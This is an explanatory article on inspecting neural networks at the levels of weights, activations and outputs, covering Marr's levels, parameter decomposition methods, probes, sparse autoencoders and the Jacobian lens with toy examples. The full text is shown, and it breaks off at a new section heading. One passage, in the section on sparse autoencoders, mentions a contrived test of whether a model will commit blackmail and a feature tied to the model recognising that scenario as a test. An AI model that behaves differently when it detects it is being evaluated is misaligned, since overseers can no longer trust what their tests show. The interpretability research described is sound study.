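# Which levels of a neural network people can inspect, and what each level reveals about the others

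## What are the levels of a neural network, and what does it mean to inspect one?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, or parameters, which a training procedure adjusts little by little until the function's outputs fit a large body of examples. A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Current language models use a design called the transformer.

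A person can inspect such a network at several levels. The weights are stored in a file and stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network produces while processing a particular input. The last levels are the output probabilities and the text generated from them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out a network's internal procedure from its weights and activations.

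### One input, from text to text

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the integers 359, 71 and 66291. Tokens don't always have a meaning of their own, as "h" and "appiness" show.

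Each integer selects one row from a table of weights called the embedding. The row is a vector, or list of numbers, and the network holds one vector per token position. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector is the original row plus everything the layers have added.

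A layer has a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by a weight matrix to get a "value", then forms a weighted average of the values at the current and earlier positions. It multiplies that average by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The proportions in the average also depend on the input. The head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for each candidate position, and a position contributes more the better its key matches the query. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may start with features of both sport and animals and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

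Finally, the unembedding, another weight matrix, turns the last vector into logits, one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

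OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives sizes for two models whose weights anyone can download. The sizes for the smaller model are as follows.

| Stage | What there is to look at in gpt-oss-20b | Stored or recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 20.9 billion numbers in a 12.8 GiB file | Stored; the same for every input |
| Tokens | One of 201,088 integers per position | Follow from the input text |
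| Residual stream | 2,880 numbers per position, updated through 24 layers | Recomputed for every input |
| Keys and values | 1,024 numbers per position in each layer | Computed once, then held in memory during generation |
| Logits and probabilities | 201,088 of each for every new token | Recomputed at each step |
| Text | The sampled tokens | Kept, and fed back in as input |

For comparison, the 2019 model GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 768 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *VASAE* (2026), a study of ways to label directions in activations.

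Activations are normally discarded after use, but the software caches each token's keys and values because later tokens need them. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), a test of the resources needed to run the model, measured the model's memory use with this cache in place. How much of the model's text a user sees depends on the surrounding product, because OpenAI trained the model to put its reasoning trace, the text it writes before the final answer, in a separate channel.

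Real designs also depart from the simple picture in ways that affect inspection. The feed-forward part of each gpt-oss-20b layer contains 32 alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects four of them for each token. Each token uses only 3.6 billion of the model's 20.9 billion weights, so someone with the file still needs the activations to find out which weights were used. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose residual stream has several vectors per position instead of one, although each layer still receives a single vector mixed from them.

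### Network A

Nobody can follow 20.9 billion numbers by hand, but a network with two intermediate units shows the same levels on a scale where every step is open to checking. Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, present this one from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Call it network A:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

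ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Network A has nine weights, counting the biases, which are the constants that each unit adds to its sum.

| Unit | Weight on its first input | Weight on its second input | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| y | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The activations and the output depend on the input. For the four pairs of binary inputs they are:

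| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function exclusive-or.

Anyone with the two tables has access to network A, because the tables contain all its numbers. Reading the network also requires a person to attach a meaning to those numbers. Here, h1 counts the ones in the input, h2 is above zero only when both inputs are 1, and the output y equals the count, minus 2 when both inputs are 1. Prediction means saying what y will be for an input before seeing the network's answer.

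A person can have one of these without the others. Somebody who multiplies and adds as instructed will predict every output correctly without knowing what h2 stands for. Conversely, the reading just given is right for binary inputs but goes wrong for others. If x1 is 3 and x2 is 0, then h2 is 2 although only one input is above zero, and y is −1, which is not a possible value of exclusive-or. The weights determine this output, but the reading doesn't cover it because it came from only four examples.

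The gap is far wider with language models. Researchers can in principle extract every parameter and record every activation, but Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* says that these numbers neither amount to an explanation nor help much in predicting responses to new prompts. The claim about prediction needs a qualification, because researchers can calculate the output probabilities for a new prompt from the numbers by running the entire computation. They lack a shorter method that would tell them about many prompts at once without running each one.

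Researchers with complete access to a network may still understand only part of it, even when the network is very small. *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes a family that learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a member with 10 parameters, ARC derived from the weights alone that it should err about once in 13,000 random inputs, very close to the measured rate. The researchers believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters. They got stuck on the next one they studied closely, which has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. They could read some of its 16 neurons: one approximately holds the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and another holds the amount by which the most recent number raised that maximum. Most of the other neurons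 have too many strong connections for this kind of analysis, and ARC could not calculate the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as one can estimate it by running random inputs. ARC's standard is strict, because an explanation must yield a good numerical estimate of performance, and many people would settle for less.

### Which levels fix which

The weights and input together determine the activations and, through them, the output probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Inferring the activations and probabilities from the weights and input therefore takes only arithmetic. The output text also depends on the random draw made by the sampling program.

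Different inputs or weights can produce the same results at later levels, so working backwards can leave several possibilities. Network A outputs 0 for two pairs of binary inputs, 0 and 0 or 1 and 1. Activations of h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 show that one input was 1, but not which one. The activations do not determine the weights either. Replacing the second unit with ReLU(2 × x1 + 2 × x2 − 3) leaves all four rows of the table unchanged. Outputs reveal even less about the weights, since doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it leaves the output the same for every possible input. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a transformer's whole residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match, would change the numbers but not the behaviour. Even the last step, from logits to probabilities, loses information, since logits of 102, 101 and 100 give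 the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0.

People can still often infer backward if they make an assumption. If the inputs are binary and a person assumes that the weights are those of network A, an output of 1 proves that h1 was 1 and h2 was 0. Without the assumption about the weights, the proof fails, because the version with doubled weights into h1 gives the same output with h1 at 2. Anyone who infers activations from text, or weights from activations, therefore has to state what rules out the alternatives.

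### Marr's levels of description

Cognitive scientists use the word "level" in another sense, which goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982, he proposed that fully understanding an information-processing system takes three descriptions: the problem it solves (the computational level), the procedure and representations it uses to solve the problem (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level). A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues illustrates the scheme with a supermarket cash register. The register's task is addition, and its algorithm might add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as needed, or it might use binary or Roman numerals. Its implementation might be mechanical or electronic.

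Marr's levels are kinds of description, whereas weights, activations and outputs are places to take measurements. A single set of recorded activations could support the implementation-level claim that certain neurons encode whether a sentence's subject is singular. With more work, it could also support the algorithmic claim that the model finds the subject first and then picks a verb form to agree with it.

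Authors differ on where a trained network's numbers belong in Marr's scheme. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) assigns the study of weights and activations to the implementation level and the study of prompts to the computational level, and predicts that the two will meet at the algorithmic level. Keller and Eisenmann treat logic gates as the physical substrate and note that the transformer's series of matrix multiplications is already a well-defined algorithm, but add that the procedure behind a network's decisions remains hard to understand. Davies and Khakzar object in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that without some interpretation, Marr's scheme applies to a trained network only trivially, with its vectors as the representations and its run from input to output as the algorithm. Their objection seems right, because the same series of multiplications describes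 a transformer trained on chess games and one trained on recipes, so a person who wants to understand either network needs to know more than that.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing claims of AI consciousness, restates Marr's scheme as two mappings, from implementations to algorithms and from algorithms to tasks. Both are many-to-one. Identical implementations have the same algorithm and perform the same task, but systems that perform the same task can differ in both algorithm and implementation. For example, the formula ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) also computes exclusive-or, giving 0, 1, 1, 0 on the binary inputs, but it does so by subtracting one input from the other and dropping the sign, without counting ones. Similarly, two sets of commentators discussed in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argue that a language model's match with human behaviour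 does not show how humans process sentences. A description of the task can still be useful on its own. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that symbolic explanations can remain useful at the computational level even if the algorithm underneath is not symbolic. Network A, for example, does arithmetic on quantities but is usefully described in the language of logic.

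Having a network's weights is different from knowing its algorithm, because the framework assumes we already have a mapping from implementation to algorithm, and a weight file does not include one. For network A, somebody had to propose that h1 is a count. In Bau Lab's monthly *Mech Interp Puzzles*, people get the trained weights of a small network and try to work out the algorithm it has learned. It is a separate question whether there is always a single right answer.

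### Decodable, intervention, faithful

A property is decodable if somebody can recover it from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property. In Davies and Khakzar's example, a probe receives a model's vectors for "The cat meows for dinner" and labels the words determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. They also report the standard worry that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn the grammar itself, so that its results reveal more about the probe than about the model.

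In an intervention, a researcher changes a weight or an activation and observes what happens to the output. When network A receives the inputs 1 and 1, holding h2 at zero raises the output from 0 to 2, so h2 was what kept the output at 0 on that input. An edit to an activation lasts for one run, while setting the weight of −2 to zero would remove h2's influence on the output for every later input.

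An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output, rather than merely sounding plausible. ARC built a network by hand that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 99% accuracy. It uses 22 neurons to compute the maximum of all the other numbers for each position. The trained network with 432 parameters has only 16 neurons. It computes a few quantities of this kind, but ARC found no counterpart in the hand-built network for most of its neurons. An account of the hand-built network therefore correctly explains one way to do the task, but nobody has shown that it is a faithful explanation of the trained network.

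## What can a person read in the weights?

A single weight in a transformer rarely means anything by itself. It sets how much one entry of a vector contributes to one entry of another. Its value partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because the rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe would change almost every weight without affecting the model's behaviour.

Neurons, the intermediate units of a feed-forward part, look more promising because a nonlinear function such as ReLU acts on each one separately, so nobody can freely rotate them without changing the network's behaviour. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more properties than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each property then has a direction spread over many neurons, and the overlap causes little interference as long as few properties are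 present at once. Individual attention heads can also be hard to interpret, since several heads may perform one function together.

Researchers have therefore looked for other units. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) mention two older approaches in *Weights Read and Write Features*. In 2021 and 2022, Mor Geva and colleagues linked directions in the weights to output tokens. Because layers add their results to the residual stream, a person can multiply a vector stored in a feed-forward matrix by the unembedding and list the tokens it would favour. This ignores whatever later layers do to the vector. Others used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces with mutually perpendicular directions. Some of those directions were interpretable, but Cao and colleagues consider the results limited.

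### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Newer methods also write a weight matrix as a sum of pieces, but they choose the pieces differently. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, written UVᵀ, which means that two vectors, U and V, define it. To apply a piece, the network multiplies V by the input entry by entry, adds up the results to get a single number, and multiplies U by that number. V therefore determines what the piece reads from the input, and U determines what it writes to the output.

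Take a matrix W with two rows and two columns, and split it into pieces A and B.

| | W | Piece A | Piece B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Bottom row | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |

Piece A has V = (1, 1) and U = (2, 2). Piece B has V = (1, −1) and U = (1, −1). On the input (1, 1), A reads 2 and writes (4, 4), while B reads 1 − 1 = 0 and writes nothing. The full matrix also gives (4, 4), so this input uses only A. The input (1, −1) uses only B, and the output is (2, −2). A single weight doesn't show this split, since the 3 in the top left corner of the matrix is 2 from A plus 1 from B.

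The right split depends on the inputs. If the network only received (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input would need both pieces. Splitting W into its two columns would then be better, because each input would use just one. A person who had the weights but no example inputs couldn't choose between these splits.

### The four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a training procedure called adversarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD. Researchers had mostly tried its two 2025 predecessors, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, on toy models. VPD searches for pieces that meet four requirements.

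The pieces must sum to the original weights. A leftover matrix makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

VPD looks for pieces of the weights such that as few as possible are necessary on any given input. A second neural network, trained alongside the pieces, predicts from the model's activations how much each piece matters at each token position, on a scale from 0 to 1. VPD therefore needs activations to read weights. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list for the second network imply that it has over 500 million weights, which nobody has read. That is about eight times as many as in the model they used it on.

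Any combination of the unneeded pieces must be removable, fully or partly, without changing the model's output. In the example, the input (1, 1) gives (4, 4) whether B is present, absent or at half strength.

Finally, each piece should be simple. Limiting each piece to rank one partly ensures this, but a rank-one piece can still serve two unrelated purposes on different inputs. VPD therefore adds a penalty that is larger for one piece active half the time than for two pieces each active a quarter of the time.

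### Why the removals are adversarial

Removing all the unneeded pieces at once is too weak a test. Suppose the split of W also includes C, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and its negative, −C. The pieces still sum to W. On the input (1, 1), C adds (2, 0) to the output and −C adds (−2, 0), so removing both leaves the output at (4, 4) and both look unnecessary. Removing only −C gives (6, 4). The output depends on each of them, but this can be detected only by removing different combinations of pieces.

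Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme case. For every text in the training data, someone could invent a piece that reproduces the model's output on that text, and label it necessary for that text only. One last piece could make them all sum to the original weights. This decomposition would be a lookup table and would explain nothing about the model. It fails if the output on each text must stay the same when the pieces invented for other texts are left in.

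A real model has far too many combinations to try. VPD draws some at random and finds others by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the removals in whichever direction makes the output worse. Random draws alone were not enough, because when training used only random removals, an adversary could still find combinations whose reconstruction error was worse than random.

A test that gave the adversary complete freedom would be too strict, however. In a network with superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still contribute small errors, which mostly cancel. An adversary could remove only the circuits with negative errors, leaving a large positive error. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same removals on a whole batch of texts, so it has to find a flaw that affects many inputs. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

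### Results on a small language model

The test model has 67 million parameters and four layers. The decomposition split 24 matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. It used 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average token needed 205 of those 9,972, or about 2%.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces. Lower loss is better. The last column shows what fraction of its original training the model had completed when it had the same loss.

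| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, no leftover matrix | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The needed pieces alone therefore predict text about as well as the model did an eighth of the way through training. That is a real loss of detail, although few other methods have been evaluated this way. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one comparison, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks up activations instead of weights. By this measure, it recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4.

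Adversarial removals do more damage, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore matter a great deal, and the decomposition meets the third requirement only approximately.

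The main alternatives to VPD are transcoders, which are wider networks with few active units that researchers train to imitate a model's feed-forward parts. With the same number of active parts, VPD predicted text better than transcoders under three ways of counting those parts. But VPD's training objective uses the model's final output, while a transcoder's usually uses each layer's output. When both methods had the same objective, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, although its results depended less than the transcoders' on which objective the researchers used for evaluation.

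The researchers measured interpretability by giving a language model several texts on which a piece was active and one on which it wasn't, and asking it to pick the odd one out. VPD pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder units once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. VPD had a clearer advantage when they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the standard number. It kept using 6,500 to 7,000, whereas larger transcoders used more and more units by splitting broad ones into narrow ones. The stable count is some evidence that the number comes from the model rather than the tool.

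The pieces themselves are less stable. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the best-matching pieces from VPD runs with different random starting points had average cosine similarities of about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction.

### Attention spread over several heads

VPD also works on attention, which transcoders don't cover. Some pieces belong to the matrix that computes queries and others to the matrix that computes keys. The score that determines how strongly one position attends to another is a sum with one term for each pair of a query piece and a key piece. Each term multiplies what the two pieces read by a number that depends only on the weights and the distance between the tokens. A person can therefore calculate which pairs could interact strongly, and at what distance, before running a particular text,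 and needs a statistic from real data only to find the sign of the interaction.

In the model's second layer, one such pair interacts most strongly at short distances in several of the six heads. Both pieces are necessary on more than 96% of tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, every head that had attended to recent tokens did so much less. Removing other query pieces had no distinguishable effect. The behaviour belongs to a pair of pieces spread across several heads, though earlier researchers would have called one of those heads the "previous token head".

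The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which lets the model attend to the last boundary in the text. Another query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" and pairs with a key piece for "it", so the two together detect phrases like "it is". They also produce false positives, because a verb late in a text may attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

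### Following one prediction

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her", once with adversarial removals and once without.

Six pieces of the model were enough to predict "her" on their own, giving it a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. Four of them carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through the last layer's attention. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. But when an adversary chose which other pieces to leave in, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six pieces don't counteract the parts of the model that favour other words.

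With an adversary, the set grew to 150 pieces, including versions of the same two pathways. The adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443, so the set is still missing something. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same problem as the set of six, because researchers often find a circuit by removing everything else in one fixed way.

The small sets suggest hypotheses. For "The prince lost his crown", the model predicts "his" using a different set of six pieces, which are less specific to one gender. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six pieces, the model also predicted "his". The model may default to male pronouns unless it detects a cue to switch.

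In the second case, the model is given "< u , v" and has to close the bracket. It assigns ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces from the feed-forward parts of the third and fourth layers lowers this to 0.046, and the probability moves to other closing marks such as ")". Without those pieces, the model apparently still represents that something needs closing, but not which kind of bracket. Attention in the second layer carries forward information about the opening bracket, which helps trigger a more specific search for an opening bracket in the third layer. The adversarial set has 158 pieces.

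These accounts show which pieces influence which others and how strongly, but nobody can calculate the model's output from them. The pieces' labels also come from outside the weights. A language model wrote each label after seeing up to 30 texts on which the piece was active, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that some labels miss part of what a piece does.

### Editing by hand

If a piece's label is correct, changing the piece should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in the third layer that are active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly anywhere else. They left what one of these pieces responds to unchanged, but replaced its output with the direction that raises the score of the letter "o". Without any further training, the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

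Ordinary fine-tuning, though, achieved the same result with fewer side effects than the hand edit when a small add-on to the same matrix was trained on 947 examples. With ten examples, the add-on did better than the hand edit on nearby tokens but not on text in general. The researchers chose the task because the model had pieces devoted to it, so the hand edit shows that such an edit can work but not that most would. Goodfire, where four of the eight authors work, also mentions the performance gap in its *Paper Summary*. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, the author combined the two approaches by training selected pieces, and reported better performance after narrowing the selection to a single piece whose label mentioned only German.

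Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a stricter editing test with a targeted version of the method. They split only the weights that matter for a chosen set of inputs and put the rest into one large remainder per matrix. An adversary can remove the remainder on the chosen inputs, so the pieces must be sufficient without it. The remainder stays in place on ordinary text, which discourages pieces that interfere with unrelated inputs.

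The researchers tried this on a model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. The model had memorised two lines that Python programmers habitually write, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The method found 248 pieces involved in completing them. Removing the pieces specific to one line erased that completion and barely affected other text. When the researchers swapped the outputs of two pairs of pieces, the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". This is good evidence that the pieces are faithful, because the method's training doesn't optimise for swaps and the researchers tried no other pairs. When they left ordinary text out of that training, the pieces still reproduced the two completions, but removing them damaged unrelated text.

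The targeted version can also cover a larger skill. Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted 1,638 pieces for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, from the same four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues used. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of these pieces stays fairly close to the original on CSS but breaks down on everything else they tested, and on English it mostly predicts "the".

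### Larger models

In a May 2026 post that LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) published as audio, the VPD team called their approach "more-or-less ready" to scale to models people care about. Results from September 2026 suggest that the approach may need substantial changes first.

Cao and colleagues compared VPD with their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), on single matrices from larger models. ASPD pairs every piece of a weight matrix with a direction in the activations, and one switch controls both. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to travel back through all the later layers.

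The odd-one-out test gave the following scores, where guessing would give 0.20.

| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

VPD performed at or near chance on the two larger models. Cao and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, and VPD has several settings that need careful tuning for each new model, so it might do better with better tuning. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD helped only a little.

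The researchers also subtracted pieces from the real weights to see whether they could change one target direction in the activations. On Qwen-3-8B, pieces selected with ASPD concentrated the change on the target 6.7 times as well as random pieces, compared with 2.5 times for transcoders and 0.9 times for VPD. These edits still changed the target only 0.053 times as much as the other directions. On Gemma-2-2B, transcoders did better than ASPD relative to random pieces.

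ASPD reaches this scale partly by dropping the requirements that the pieces sum to the original weights and that any combination of unneeded pieces be removable. Cao and colleagues dropped these requirements because they found that they had mixed or negative effects. As a result, ASPD's pieces approximate what a matrix does on typical text, and they may include cancelling pairs like C and −C in the small example. People can interpret them and make edits with them, but they are weaker evidence about the mechanism than VPD's pieces would be if VPD worked at that size.

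The Qwen-3-8B result also covers a single matrix, the attention output in layer 17. Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to only one whole model, GPT-2 small, which it split into 442,368 pieces. In it they recovered parts of a known circuit for sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", in which the model has to avoid repeating Tom. Removing one pair of query and key pieces largely suppressed the attention to the repeated name. Some other pieces were broader than the mechanism the researchers were looking for, and a few remained only partly understood.

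None of the three studies splits all the weights of a model with billions of parameters, or any part of a model with experts like gpt-oss-20b, which has about 300 times as many weights as VPD's test model. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that the full method would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to reach frontier models, which have no known answers to check it against. They also point out that networks sometimes do one task in several redundant ways, so a decomposition may keep just enough pieces to reproduce the behaviour and miss the rest. Interpreting the pieces is another obstacle. Predicting one pronoun in a four-layer model involved 150 of them, and Bushnaq and colleagues, who hope to automate this work, did not try to understand them all.

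## What can a person read in the activations?

Activations show what a network has computed about one text, up to a given layer and token. Reading them one number at a time fails for much the same reasons as it does with weights, so researchers look for directions instead. An activation with 2,880 entries is a point in 2,880-dimensional space, and a property such as "this text is in Spanish" may correspond to how far the point lies along one direction.

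### Probes

A linear probe measures the position along such a line. The researcher picks a property, collects some inputs that have it and some that lack it, and records the activations on both. To build the simplest probe, the researcher subtracts one group's average activation from the other's, which gives a direction. Multiplying a new activation by this direction entry by entry and adding up the results gives a single score for the property. Somebody first has to think of the property, label examples and assume that it lies along a straight line, so a probe for Spanish can't reveal a property that nobody labelled.

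Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by changing the activation along it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They gave it the problem "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly answers with 49, after intermediate results of 21 and 42. To replace the 21, they took the average activation on prompts where the first step gives some other number, subtracted the average where it gives 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer. The model switched to the answer implied by the new number when the edit was made about 71% of the way through the layers, but not when it was made earlier or later. Replacing the 42 worked at about 79%, and replacing the 49 worked only in the last few layers.

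Without an intervention, a successful probe is much weaker evidence that the network uses the information the probe recovers. Suppose network A had a third unit, h3 = ReLU(x1), with an output weight of 0. A probe on h3 would recover x1 perfectly, which isn't possible from h1 and h2 alone, but setting h3 to any number would leave y unchanged.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to choose the properties in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. For an activation x, it computes

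f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The vector f gives the strength of each feature, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term adds up the feature strengths, which penalises using many features at once. The researcher sets λ to choose how much this penalty counts relative to accuracy. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long. Some versions drop the second term and allow a fixed number of active features.

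An autoencoder can reproduce the activation (2, 2) by using the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strength 2 each, at a penalty of 4λ. It can also use the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) alone with strength 2.83, at a penalty of 2.83λ, so training favors describing this activation with one feature. This method relies on the assumption that the network's own representations are also sums of a few directions, but training will produce features even if they aren't.

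As with the pieces of a weight matrix, people label a feature from the texts on which it is most active, and the label can be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues found a feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appears to respond to fake or suspicious content but could easily be labelled "technical prose". It was most active on passages about neutron capture by bismuth-209, a graph-algorithms conference in Tallinn and a measurement of the Hubble constant. The passages turned out to include hoaxes and April Fools' papers, and the vocabulary tokens most closely tied to the feature's direction included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature was also active on a contrived scenario that researchers use to test whether a model will commit blackmail. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it there, the model's output identified the scenario as a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28, which would be unlikely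 if the feature represented technical prose.

Autoencoders trained from different random starting points also learn partly different features, so finding a feature in one autoencoder does not prove that the network has a matching unit.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The tokens "fake" and "fraud" came from a lens, which expresses an activation in the model's vocabulary. The oldest and simplest lens is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to a residual-stream vector from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a ranked list of tokens.

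The logit lens assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, this is roughly true near the end of the network, but less true in earlier layers. On a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken middle step is Mars, the logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the later layers of Sonnet 4.5, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before that. The tuned lens is meant to fix this by fitting a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's eventual output. But it matches that output so closely that, on the same prompt, it shows "red" from 38% of the way through the model and hides the Mars step.

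The Jacobian lens replaces the later layers with an estimate of their average effect. Take the vector h at layer ℓ and token position t, and change it slightly. The final vector at t, and at every later position t′, will change a little as well. The derivative of the final vector with respect to h is a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j says how much entry i of the final vector changes for each unit of change in entry j of h. It depends on the text. For one text it mixes what h generally makes the model say with whatever the model happens to be doing there, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens:

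J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the unembedding and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took the derivative of the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

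An example with two dimensions and three tokens, leaving out the rescaling, shows the steps. The unembedding has the rows (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "the". The activation is (2, 0). The corpus has only two texts. The Jacobian has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) on text 1, and (−1, 1) and (1, 0) on text 2. The average Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

| Matrix applied to (2, 0) | Result | "cat" | "dog" | "the" |
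|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (logit lens) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Jacobian of text 1 | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Jacobian of text 2 | (−2, 2) | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average (Jacobian lens) | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The activation raises "cat" on one text and lowers it on the other, so the two effects cancel in the average. It raises "dog" on both. Softmax turns the last row into probabilities of 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02, so the top word is "dog" with the Jacobian lens, whereas it was "cat" with the logit lens.

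Multiplying the unembedding by the average Jacobian gives one direction per token, called a J-lens vector, in the activation's coordinates. In the toy case, "dog" has (1, 0) and "cat" has (0, 1). A swap exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation and leaves the rest unchanged. Swapping "dog" and "cat" turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), for which the lens outputs "cat".

The Jacobian lens multiplies the whole activation by a derivative, which describes only the effect of small changes, so the readout is an extrapolation and needs checking. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on six sets of prompts with known unspoken steps. It recovered more of those steps than the logit lens or the tuned lens on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On the two-step factual prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for the unspoken step disturbed the output about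 twice as much as removing the corresponding vector given by either of the other lenses. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which the researchers count in its favour because they wanted to see the computation rather than its result.

### Unspoken steps and swapped concepts

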